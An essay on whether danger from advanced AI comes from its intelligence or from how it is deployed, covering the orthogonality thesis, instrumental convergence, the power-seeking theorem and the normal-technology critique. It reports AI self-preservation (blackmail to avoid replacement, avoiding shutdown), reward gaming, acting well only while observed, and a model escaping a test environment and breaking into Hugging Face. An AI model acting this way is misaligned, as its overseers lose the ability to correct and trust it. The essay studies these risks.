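# Does the danger of advanced AI lie in its intelligence or in how it interacts with people?

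## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Debates about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concern the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Samuel Butler expressed an early form of this worry in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the mathematician Alan Turing cited the novel the one time he wrote about machines taking control.

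People who think advanced AI may be dangerous disagree about where the danger comes from. On the capability-centred account, the main source is the systems' own ability, once it is far enough beyond human ability. On the interaction-centred account, the main source is how AI systems, people and institutions interact, and the rules that govern those interactions. For example, companies compete, managers delegate decisions to software, and what the software does changes what people do next.

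Suppose a laboratory runs a highly capable AI model on a sealed computer, where researchers type in questions and read the answers. A company uses an exact copy to handle its payments and contracts. Software passes the company's copy invoices, gives it credentials for the bank account, lets it send offers to suppliers, and returns the result of each step so that it can choose the next one. Without those tools, the two copies would score the same on any test, but only the company's copy can empty an account or commit the company to a ruinous deal before anyone checks.

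Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that identical models can carry different risks in different deployments, and that even a system confined to text has some influence because people act on what they read. Someone who holds the capability-centred account will emphasise this influence, since a clever enough system might persuade someone to let it out of the sealed room. Someone who holds the interaction-centred account will ask why the company connected the other copy to its bank.

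### The main terms

Capability is what a system can do on a specified task, however it works internally. Intelligence is general problem-solving ability, although some writers define it more broadly as the ability to achieve goals. The broader definition makes it partly true by definition that great intelligence leads to great power, because a system that reliably achieves large goals in the world already has power.

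Philosophers use "intelligence" in other senses too. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) contrast two of them. Nick Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at instrumental reasoning, which means finding good means to whatever ends a system has. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon also include the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. Bales and colleagues think the risk arguments require neither a unified notion of intelligence nor consciousness. In their view, the arguments depend on a system being very good at the tasks that help in gaining power, which they suggest calling "supercapability".

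Agency is choosing and carrying out actions over time to reach a goal, with little step-by-step direction. The company's copy has more agency than the laboratory's because of the software and permissions around it. Access means the tools, money, data, permissions and helpers that a deployed system can use. Power is the ability to change the world, including what other people do. A system can have much capability and little power, as the sealed copy does.

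Control is harder to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that engineering definitions assume a controller who can intervene physically, yet governments and teachers control a good deal without physical means. For AI, control is the practical ability of people and institutions to notice, correct or stop what the systems do. The company would lose some of this ability if no employee still knew how to pay the suppliers by hand, even if it kept every legal right to switch its system off. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly treat control as a property of the whole arrangement: whether anyone can see the harmful activity and trace it to its source, has the authority to interrupt it, and has something to fall back on afterwards.

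So control comes in degrees, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* concludes that people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence (AI with general abilities far beyond any human's). Other writers reserve the phrase "loss of control" for something much more severe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts a definition under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". People who use these different definitions can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

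The definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. Loss of control is active when AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them, for example by disabling oversight. It is passive when people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control weakens.

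Two further terms describe how AI systems could gain power. In a handover, people give AI systems authority or access that they could have withheld. In a takeover, AI systems acquire decisive power against the will of the people who held it. A handover can make a later takeover easier, so both may occur in the same course of events.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is one of three outcomes, which Sienicki and Sienicki define separately because each takes a different argument to establish.

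- **Human extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions and left survivors would fall short of it.
- **Irreversible collapse of civilization:** people survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. Recovery would not have to restore today's institutions or technology, so a collapse lasting centuries might still be reversible.
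- **Permanent disempowerment:** humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its future, along with any realistic way of getting it back. People could be numerous, healthy and rich throughout.

Disempowerment could follow a takeover, but it could also be gradual. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a single seizure of power. Each step might look sensible to whoever took it.

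Sienicki and Sienicki keep the sudden and the gradual route apart in a short piece of probability. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a causal part, let E be the occurrence of at least one of the three outcomes, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

The first term covers disasters from which humanity never recovers. The second covers permanent losses that occur without any disaster, including gradual disempowerment. The formula has no numbers attached and is mainly useful for checking arguments. An estimate of existential risk that considers only explosions, plagues and coups implicitly sets the second term to zero. An argument that AI could do terrible damage addresses P(C) but leaves Q open, since permanence needs separate evidence.

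### Three readings of "the danger lies in"

The claim that the danger lies in intelligence, or in interaction, may mean that the factor is necessary for a catastrophe, that it is sufficient for one, or that changing it would most alter the outcome. A forest fire illustrates the difference between these meanings. It needs oxygen, dry wood and a spark. Each is necessary and none is sufficient alone, but people still say the spark caused the fire.

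*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) treats the first two readings as matters of degree. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is the probability of e given c, and its necessity is the probability that e does not occur given that c is absent. A factor can be high in one and low in the other. Oxygen, for example, is fully necessary for the fire but barely sufficient, since forests stand in oxygen for decades without burning.

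A cause need not be necessary for its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* gives the case of a terminally ill patient who dies of a morphine overdose. The overdose killed her, though she would have died without it. Similarly, if several routes lead to an AI catastrophe, a factor could cause it along one route and be absent from the others.

Under the third reading, the answer depends on circumstances, which the other two readings can obscure. In one hypothetical forest, the wood is dry on 90% of days, a spark lands on 2% of days, the two are independent, and a fire starts whenever they coincide. A spark raises that day's chance of fire from zero to 90%, while dry wood raises it from zero to only 2%. In a second, wetter forest with frequent lightning, the wood is dry on 2% of days and a spark lands on 90%. There, dry wood raises the chance of fire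 from zero to 90%, and a spark raises it to only 2%. Both forests burn on 1.8% of days, and fire works the same way in each.

AI fits this pattern fairly well. If companies will connect whatever system they can buy to their bank accounts, access is nearly always there, like the dry wood in the first forest, and a rise in capability makes the difference. Institutions make the difference if very capable systems are everywhere and some institutions let them do more than others. In either forest, a warden who could ban every spark or soak every tree would end the fires, so the factor that most raises a risk may not be the easiest one to remove.

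What people take for granted also affects what they call the cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that abnormal conditions count as causes and normal ones as background. In Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), oxygen is background to an ordinary fire but a cause of a fire in a laboratory chamber normally kept free of it. Similarly, writers who take competition between companies for granted will tend to name intelligence as the source of the danger, while those who take rising capability for granted will tend to name competition.

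Assigning each factor a share of the blame would not settle the dispute either. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) compares two ways of building a wall. When both men are bricklayers, a count of each man's bricks shows how much of the wall is his work. When one man only prepares mortar for his partner to use, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick tells nobody how to divide the credit. A catastrophe that needed both a capable system and a company willing to connect it would be like the second case. Researchers can still ask how much the risk varies with each factor, but the answer holds only for the range of conditions they have examined.

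Much of the disagreement about AI comes from switching between these readings. Someone who says "A brilliant system in a sealed room hurts nobody" is denying that intelligence is sufficient for harm. "No dull system could overpower humanity" is a claim that intelligence is necessary, at least for a takeover. People treat these claims as rivals, but both can be true. The answer may also depend on the outcome, since high intelligence could be necessary for a takeover but not for gradual disempowerment.

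### Where the disagreements start

Confusion of this kind does not explain the whole dispute, and one study has tried to measure what else contributes to it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks down the arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives. The study covers episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, with two episodes missing.

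Language models first summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each summary into reasoning chains made up of a conclusion, its premises and the links between them. Every premise had to be a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation. At each step, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their results with the source and made the final version. The models also filled in premises that speakers had left unsaid, and about three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one of these added premises.

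This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared optimistic chains with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 9,182 pairs in all, and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. They searched those pairs for root disagreements, which are conflicts that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

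Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots but only 28.6% of the premises, and forecasts made up 25.7% of the roots but only 10.7% of the premises. Present and past facts made up 19.0% of the roots and 38.6% of the premises. Values accounted for 11.1% of the roots and definitions for about 4%. So the two sides mostly accept each other's facts and want the same things, but disagree about what causes what and what will happen.

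Koçak and colleagues examine one pair of thinkers in most detail. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. The models found seven conflicts between them and traced these to three underlying questions: whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones before the damage became permanent, and whether the historical record of countermeasures catching up with new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second try.

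The low figure for definitions is some evidence against the idea that the dispute is merely verbal. It is weaker evidence about the three readings, because the coding has no separate category for a slide from "necessary" to "sufficient" within a causal claim. The study also sorts speakers into optimists and pessimists, a division that cuts across the one between capability and interaction. The largest pessimistic group, 14 chains from 12 speakers, concerns the danger of a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human welfare. Another seven chains are about the danger that states or companies will use AI to dominate everyone else. Three optimistic chains rest on the claim that control, not intelligence, decides the risk.

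One podcast is a narrow source of evidence, since a single host invited the guests and people may reason differently in private. The machine extraction is also open to doubt. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from the machine-written summaries, and the percentages come from a later step, in which the models compared chains and classified the conflicts. The prompts were also tuned repeatedly on this corpus. Koçak and colleagues cite in support an earlier project in which opposing experts argued with each other for months, and which also traced their differences more to causal models and forecasts than to morals.

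Experts also disagree about whether AI is a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around these two views. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many respondents did not know specific AI safety concepts, so the two groups may disagree partly because one has never encountered certain arguments.

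## The case that superhuman capability is itself the danger

The argument that superhuman capability is itself the danger has five steps. People will build systems with far more than human ability. These systems will pursue goals. Their goals will differ from the ones their makers intended. Whatever the goals are, resources and survival will usually help to achieve them. A system that far outmatches people will be able to secure both in ways that harm people. These steps come from different writers, and some have much better support than others.

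### Machines that design better machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect systems far beyond human ability. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

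Good was hopeful as well as worried. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He put the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world (at least £100 billion, on one estimate), but added that the value might be negative, since humanity might become redundant. In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good had said that the explosion could bring utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

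By definition, an ultraintelligent machine could improve on itself, but the definition doesn't specify by how much or how fast. Suppose each generation of machines gains half as much ability as the one before. Even over endless generations, the total gain would be only twice the first, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the last, ability grows without limit. Whether an explosion follows depends on which of these patterns machine design fits, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

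The best-known defenders of the argument today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI also makes the case in *The Problem*, an online statement that its staff wrote independently of the book.

MIRI adds physical reasons to think that AI ability will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but engineers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In about a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training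 that used no human games.

These comparisons are good evidence that AI capability need not stop at the human level. They are weaker evidence about how fast AI will progress, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself, while a new drug or engine needs slow tests in the physical world.

### Intelligence without good intentions

Good wanted designers to give the machines the right aim. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a machine would not necessarily find that aim on its own, however intelligent it was. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A system could be enormously intelligent, in Bostrom's instrumental sense, and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

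Part of the support for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a system could learn every fact about human values without coming to share them. The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a strong enough desire could outweigh those beliefs, or a very intelligent system might never form them.

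Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still schedule his operations for Tuesdays with perfect efficiency, and by "intelligence" Bostrom means only that kind of efficiency.

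Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) that the fear of rogue AI contradicts itself, because the feared system would have to be general enough to overpower humanity yet unable to notice when literal obedience has become absurd. A chess engine doesn't need to notice such things, because the rules fix its goal and every position it will face. Plans in the real world keep going wrong, and people cope by stepping back to ask whether a plan still makes sense. On their view, stepping back is part of pursuing a goal in the real world, so a truly general intelligence would question an absurd command.

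Archer and Suhendra think today's language models cannot do this. They call the models "plot extenders" that continue a story from its context but cannot judge the story itself to be absurd. They interpret an Anthropic model's use of blackmail to prevent its replacement as a sign of limited generality rather than rebellion.

The usual reply is that understanding what people meant does not make an agent want to do it. *Orthogonality*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agent can be intelligent enough to understand kindness without valuing it. A swindler may know exactly what a customer wants, and that knowledge makes the fraud easier. A system could likewise predict that its makers would call its plan absurd and still carry it out, because the plan is absurd only by the standard of their goals. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to revise their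 subgoals constantly as they learn, but these revisions need not change the final goal.

The objection also works best against stories in which a machine follows a foolish order literally. MIRI worries more that developers cannot reliably give a system the goal they choose, so that it ends up with a goal unrelated to anything they asked for and has no command to question.

The objection's more promising claim is about competence. Perhaps no system can manage long, messy projects without questioning its own plans, and perhaps this habit spreads to its final goals. Archer and Suhendra make a good case for the first half of this claim but a much weaker one for the second. Bales and colleagues answer a similar argument from Müller and Cannon by pointing out that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any self-examination that transformed them. Humans have general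 intelligence if anything does, so general intelligence and dangerous goals can at least occur together.

Even if a highly intelligent mind could have almost any goal, that doesn't establish how likely strange goals are in the systems people will actually build. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending the modest claim that such minds are possible, then drawing conclusions from the bolder claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no connection in practice. The online encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, on Arbital, holds a stronger version of the thesis, which still doesn't establish that bolder claim. It says that an agent with a strange goal need not be any more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. If aliens offered someone a fortune to bring about a strange outcome, that person could work out how to do it,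 and an agent that wanted the outcome for its own sake could use the same reasoning.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which designs would work, and developers do not pick designs at random. Bales and colleagues report that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects human intentions, training material and technical limits to constrain the goals of real systems. So while the thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, any reason to expect harmful ones has to come from how training works.

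### Why different goals call for the same means

According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some of a system's behaviour is predictable even if its final goal could be almost anything, because certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals. They include staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, and gaining intelligence, technology and resources. A system whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it will calculate fewer digits if someone switches it off. It has the same reason to avoid being given a different goal.

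Limited goals offer less protection than one might expect. Suppose a system's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to confirm that its check was accurate. Each round adds less certainty than the last, but if the system loses nothing by using resources and no other action is worth more to it, it has no reason to stop.

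Some critics accept parts of the list and reject others. Bales and colleagues describe an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI system might avoid improving itself because, like its human makers, it might be unable to control the goals of a more capable successor. If Salib is right, the explosion that Good predicted could stall because AI systems would be unwilling to design their successors. Good had considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it wants to keep its job, and he answered that the machine could improve itself gradually instead. But gradual changes can also alter a system's goals, so this answer works only if the goals survive each improvement. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several of the supposedly convergent subgoals and found a plausible case for only some of them.

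Bostrom's conclusion that a superintelligence would acquire resources without limit applies mainly to what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rival. Competitors of similar strength may already hold the resources, or may make expansion not worthwhile. An agent among equals might even adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, in a way others could verify, because otherwise nobody would deal with it. So even in the capability-centred argument, a system's behaviour depends partly on what other agents exist and how strong they are.

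### What the shutdown theorem proves

Part of the convergence thesis now has a mathematical form. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, and the agent's actions move it from state to state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward. The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on rewards along the way.

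Suppose such an agent has two possible actions. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a junction, from which it can go to state A, B or C and stay there for good. Draw a reward for shutdown and for each of A, B and C independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties have probability zero, so exactly one of the four rewards is the highest, and by symmetry each has a 1/4 chance of being it. Accepting shutdown is optimal only when shutdown has the highest reward. Therefore

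P(avoiding shutdown is optimal) = 3/4.

If an agent can reach n states besides shutdown, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is n/(n + 1), so 99 such states give 99/100. Avoiding shutdown is usually optimal because the best reward usually lies in one of the other states, so the calculation does not need to assume that the agent wants to survive.

The theorem does not require random rewards. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest number lands on shutdown in 6 of them and on A, B or C in the other 18. Turner and colleagues generalise this count. If one set of end states contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. One of their examples is Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. Running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying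 alive leaves thousands of end states within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

This argument depends on counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers do not choose rewards at random. If they give shutdown the highest reward, an optimal agent will accept shutdown every time, even if it has 99 alternatives. The agent's patience also matters, because an agent that counts only the next state's reward would compare shutdown with the junction and be equally likely to prefer either.

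It is also not always optimal to keep more options open. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one action can lead to any of three end states, while another can lead to only two of them, but by a shorter path. If each end state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the best end state is one of those two two-thirds of the time, and the action with more options then takes longer to reach it.

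The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal. It does not show that a system can obtain power, either. In the example, the agent reaches A by choosing to go there, and nothing tries to stop it. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They do show that avoiding shutdown can be the best policy for most goals without any human-like drive behind it, which answers the objection that the worry comes entirely from treating machines as people.

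An appendix to the paper addresses the link between ability and power more directly. It describes a world with five possible end states. To reach either of two of them, the agent must find one particular action among an astronomically large number. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average. One that has learned to reach the three easy states gets 3/4, and one that can reach all five gets 5/6. The agent starts from the same place each time, so the whole increase comes from knowing more. But learning to reach the two hard states adds only 1/12, compared with 1/4 for learning to reach the three easy ones.

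### Why the goals would be the wrong ones

Since companies do not choose goals at random, the argument needs a separate reason to expect bad goals, and a reason to expect that the systems will have goals at all. MIRI holds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A system that can finish a large engineering project has to return to its target each time something blocks the way, much as the chess program Stockfish makes a new plan whenever its opponent spoils the old one. People who interfere with the project are then obstacles too. According to Bales and colleagues, Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, thinks that developers could and should build advanced AI without goals of this sort. Developers may be able to do this, but customers want systems that finish long projects, and the leading companies are trying to supply them.

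MIRI argues that the goals would be wrong because developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them piece by piece. Training adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well, but developers cannot tell what goal, if any, produces that behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them cravings, including one for sweet and fatty food, that coincided with good nutrition until people invented junk food.

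Bales and colleagues give two examples from real AI systems. In the first, developers chose the wrong reward for a system playing a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points without finishing the race. Another system learned in training to gather apples and to pick up shields for protection against monsters, and it kept collecting shields in places with no monsters, where they were useless.

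Such cases show that training can produce goals nobody intended, but the systems were weak and the researchers noticed what had gone wrong. MIRI expects such problems to become harder to notice once a system can recognise a test, because behaving well under observation is then a good strategy for almost any goal. Tests in which the system cannot take over would not show what it would do if it could, so developers would have to get the goals right the first time they built a system that could take over.

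On this reasoning, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. But there is also little direct evidence for the prediction of bad behaviour, since its supporters expect the decisive evidence to arrive too late. They must therefore rely heavily on the comparison with evolution, which is imperfect. Developers can examine a network partway through training and retrain it, and evolution had no equivalent, though MIRI doubts that developers' tools for looking inside a network are good enough to help.

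### Decisive strategic advantage

Wrong goals do little harm in a system that people can overrule. But Bostrom suggests that the first superintelligence might gain an advantage large enough to let it shape the future of life from Earth according to its own preferences. MIRI and others call this a decisive strategic advantage.

MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. In one week they would do about 190 years of thinking. Fighting a war against them would be like sending an eleventh-century army against a modern one.

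MIRI admits that thinking faster does not speed up everything else, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster does not make the weekly shopping a hundred times quicker. It answers that fast thinkers would plan more and test less, as designers of space probes already do, and would favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow much quicker experiments. Whether thought can replace this much testing is central to the objection that intelligence is not power, which the next section discusses.

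A decisive advantage also requires a lead over other AI systems. A commenter on *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong objected that the case depends on a very fast rise from human-level to superhuman ability. With a slower rise, people would first meet many systems of intermediate strength. Some would presumably fail visibly, and no single system would necessarily be far ahead of the rest.

Good (1962) proposed that there should eventually be only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. But Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a single machine without rivals. Such a machine is safe only if it is docile. Good assumed docility in his argument, but MIRI thinks nobody knows how to achieve it.

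### Why better rules would not be enough

People who hold the interaction-centred account may reply that society has long lived with powerful and selfish actors. Contracts, courts and markets keep large companies roughly in line even when those companies remain selfish. Defenders of the capability-centred account answer that such rules work only when someone can catch and punish those who break them. A court can enforce a contract because it can recognise a breach and has the police behind it. A system that outthinks everyone who enforces the rules could conceal a breach, find a legal route to the same end, or obey until nobody could stop it.

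Bostrom's pi-calculating system shows why even decades of honest dealing would be little reassurance. While people are strong, cooperating with them may be the system's best way to get more digits of pi. If it came to expect more digits from destroying them, its conduct would change at once, without any change in its goal.

Trade may not protect people either. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything. MIRI replies that this fails when one side can gain more by overpowering the other than by trading. People fed horses in return for work until cars did the work better, and then sent many of the surplus horses to be made into glue.

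Suppose, for illustration, that a system gains 5 units from trading with people and 100 from taking their resources, minus whatever it loses in the conflict. Trade is better as long as the system would lose more than 95. Laws, guards and rival AI systems can all keep that loss high. The capability-centred claim is that the loss shrinks as the system becomes more capable, until no arrangement can keep it above 95. Good rules might work very well on a system only somewhat cleverer than the people around it. For the claim to be true, they would have to fail against one that could outthink all the enforcers together, including any AI systems that helped them.

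MIRI thinks it makes no difference whether a company or an army builds superintelligence, or whether the country is a democracy. People could bury the system underground without any connections, but it would then be useless, and they build AI to use it. This argument depends on people always being willing to give the system access. MIRI does think institutions matter before anyone builds such a system, and in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* Yudkowsky argues for a law against making AI more capable.

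### How sure the argument allows anyone to be

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% if there is no aggressive policy response in the near future. The argument's conclusion depends on all five of its steps. If each step has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For that chance to reach 90%, each step needs a probability of about 98%.

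MIRI could answer that some of the steps could happen in several ways. A system could try several methods of takeover at once and would need only one to succeed, which makes that step more probable. But this doesn't make it more probable that the system will have goals or that training will get them wrong. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone but criticises the book for not properly defending other important assumptions.

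Bales and colleagues think readers should treat arguments of this kind as attempts to show that a conclusion is plausible, not to prove it. They cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked through a similar argument and put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. If each of the five steps is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. Most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a far smaller chance of crashing, so the argument can justify great concern even if it is far less certain than MIRI believes.

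## The case that intelligence alone is not enough

Many critics of the capability-centred account accept that AI systems may become far cleverer than people, but reject the account's last step, which holds that a sufficiently superhuman system could secure whatever it needed. Their shared argument is roughly that an AI system needs power to cause a catastrophe, and that power depends on authority, trust, money, tools and people's cooperation. They conclude that intelligence is not sufficient for a catastrophe, because it does not reliably bring these things.

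The first premise is true of a takeover but less obviously true of other catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a well-meaning person may follow a mistaken recommendation, and that software may act on an output nobody has checked. Many deployments of one model may also make the same error at once. In these cases the system needs no power of its own, because the people and machines that act on its output already have enough. But the critics are mostly answering predictions of a takeover, and in that case their argument depends on its last premise, that intelligence does not reliably bring power.

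### Capability and power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much-discussed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They argue that "intelligence" is used to mean both capability and power, and that power is what matters for AI's effects. They also complain that "slippery concepts" such as superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

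A diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts two accounts of how greater capability could lead to loss of control. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who expect superintelligence think a more capable system is bound to be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think whether greater capability leads to power depends on institutions, incentives and regulation, which people can change.

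In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. One of their examples is the self-driving car. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more on the road until the existing ones drove better.

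Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that biology does not fix human ability. People owe most of their abilities to tools, and AI is a tool, so progress in AI often makes people more capable too. In slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability. In chess the limit is computation, and a machine that calculates faster wins. Writing has intrinsic limits, presumably because even a perfect writer could improve a good memo only so much. In medical research the limit is knowledge, which has to come from experiments. Narayanan argues that most tasks are unlike chess, so he and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion.

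The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very fast, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper compares the claim that superintelligence is incoherent to a spoof paper that "proved" no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a long thin snake is bigger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

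This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that a system as far above people as Mozart was above the shrew would have power over them. The AI Futures Project argues that a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to remove other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Some of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are other people's decisions, which a clever enough system might change by persuasion, payment or deceit. Others are physical, such as the slow tests that a new drug needs, and persuasion can't remove them.

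People may also grant AI authority more readily than institutions do. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, when hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis. Most of the doctors had not waited for their hospitals to approve it. So slow adoption of official systems is weak evidence that AI will gain influence slowly.

### Agency, resources, authority and coordination

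Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish several things that a capable system might lack. One is agency, which the surrounding software can increase, for example by giving a model memory. Another is resources, such as a database that can supply facts missing from the model's training, or an outside service that can carry out an operation the model could otherwise only describe.

Authority is permission to make decisions for someone else. It can differ from what a system is able to do, because a system may have technical access to accounts it has no permission to use, or may influence the person who does have permission. A rule that a human must approve each action gives little protection if the human approves everything without reading it. The last item is coordination, meaning the combined effect of many systems, people and organisations, which can be large even if no participant intends it.

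They summarise the relationship in a formula:

effective power = F(c, a, r, d, k; η),

where c stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for resources, d for delegated authority, k for coordination, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. They deliberately leave F unspecified. They also describe agency, resources, authority and coordination as possible contributors to risk, not as conditions that every route to catastrophe must meet.

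The common argument depends on how F combines its factors. If they multiply, a system with no resources has no power, however intelligent it is. If one factor can replace another, great intelligence could make up for a lack of authority. Whether intelligence can make up for a missing factor probably depends on the factor. A system with no computer to run on can do nothing, but one without permission to enter a network might get in through a security flaw.

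An incident at OpenAI is an example of the second kind. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, reports that an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment that the company had thought secure. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against such behaviour and told the model to look for advanced ways to break into systems. The model identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a possible source of useful material and used flaws in both companies' systems to get in. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and both companies fixed the flaws.

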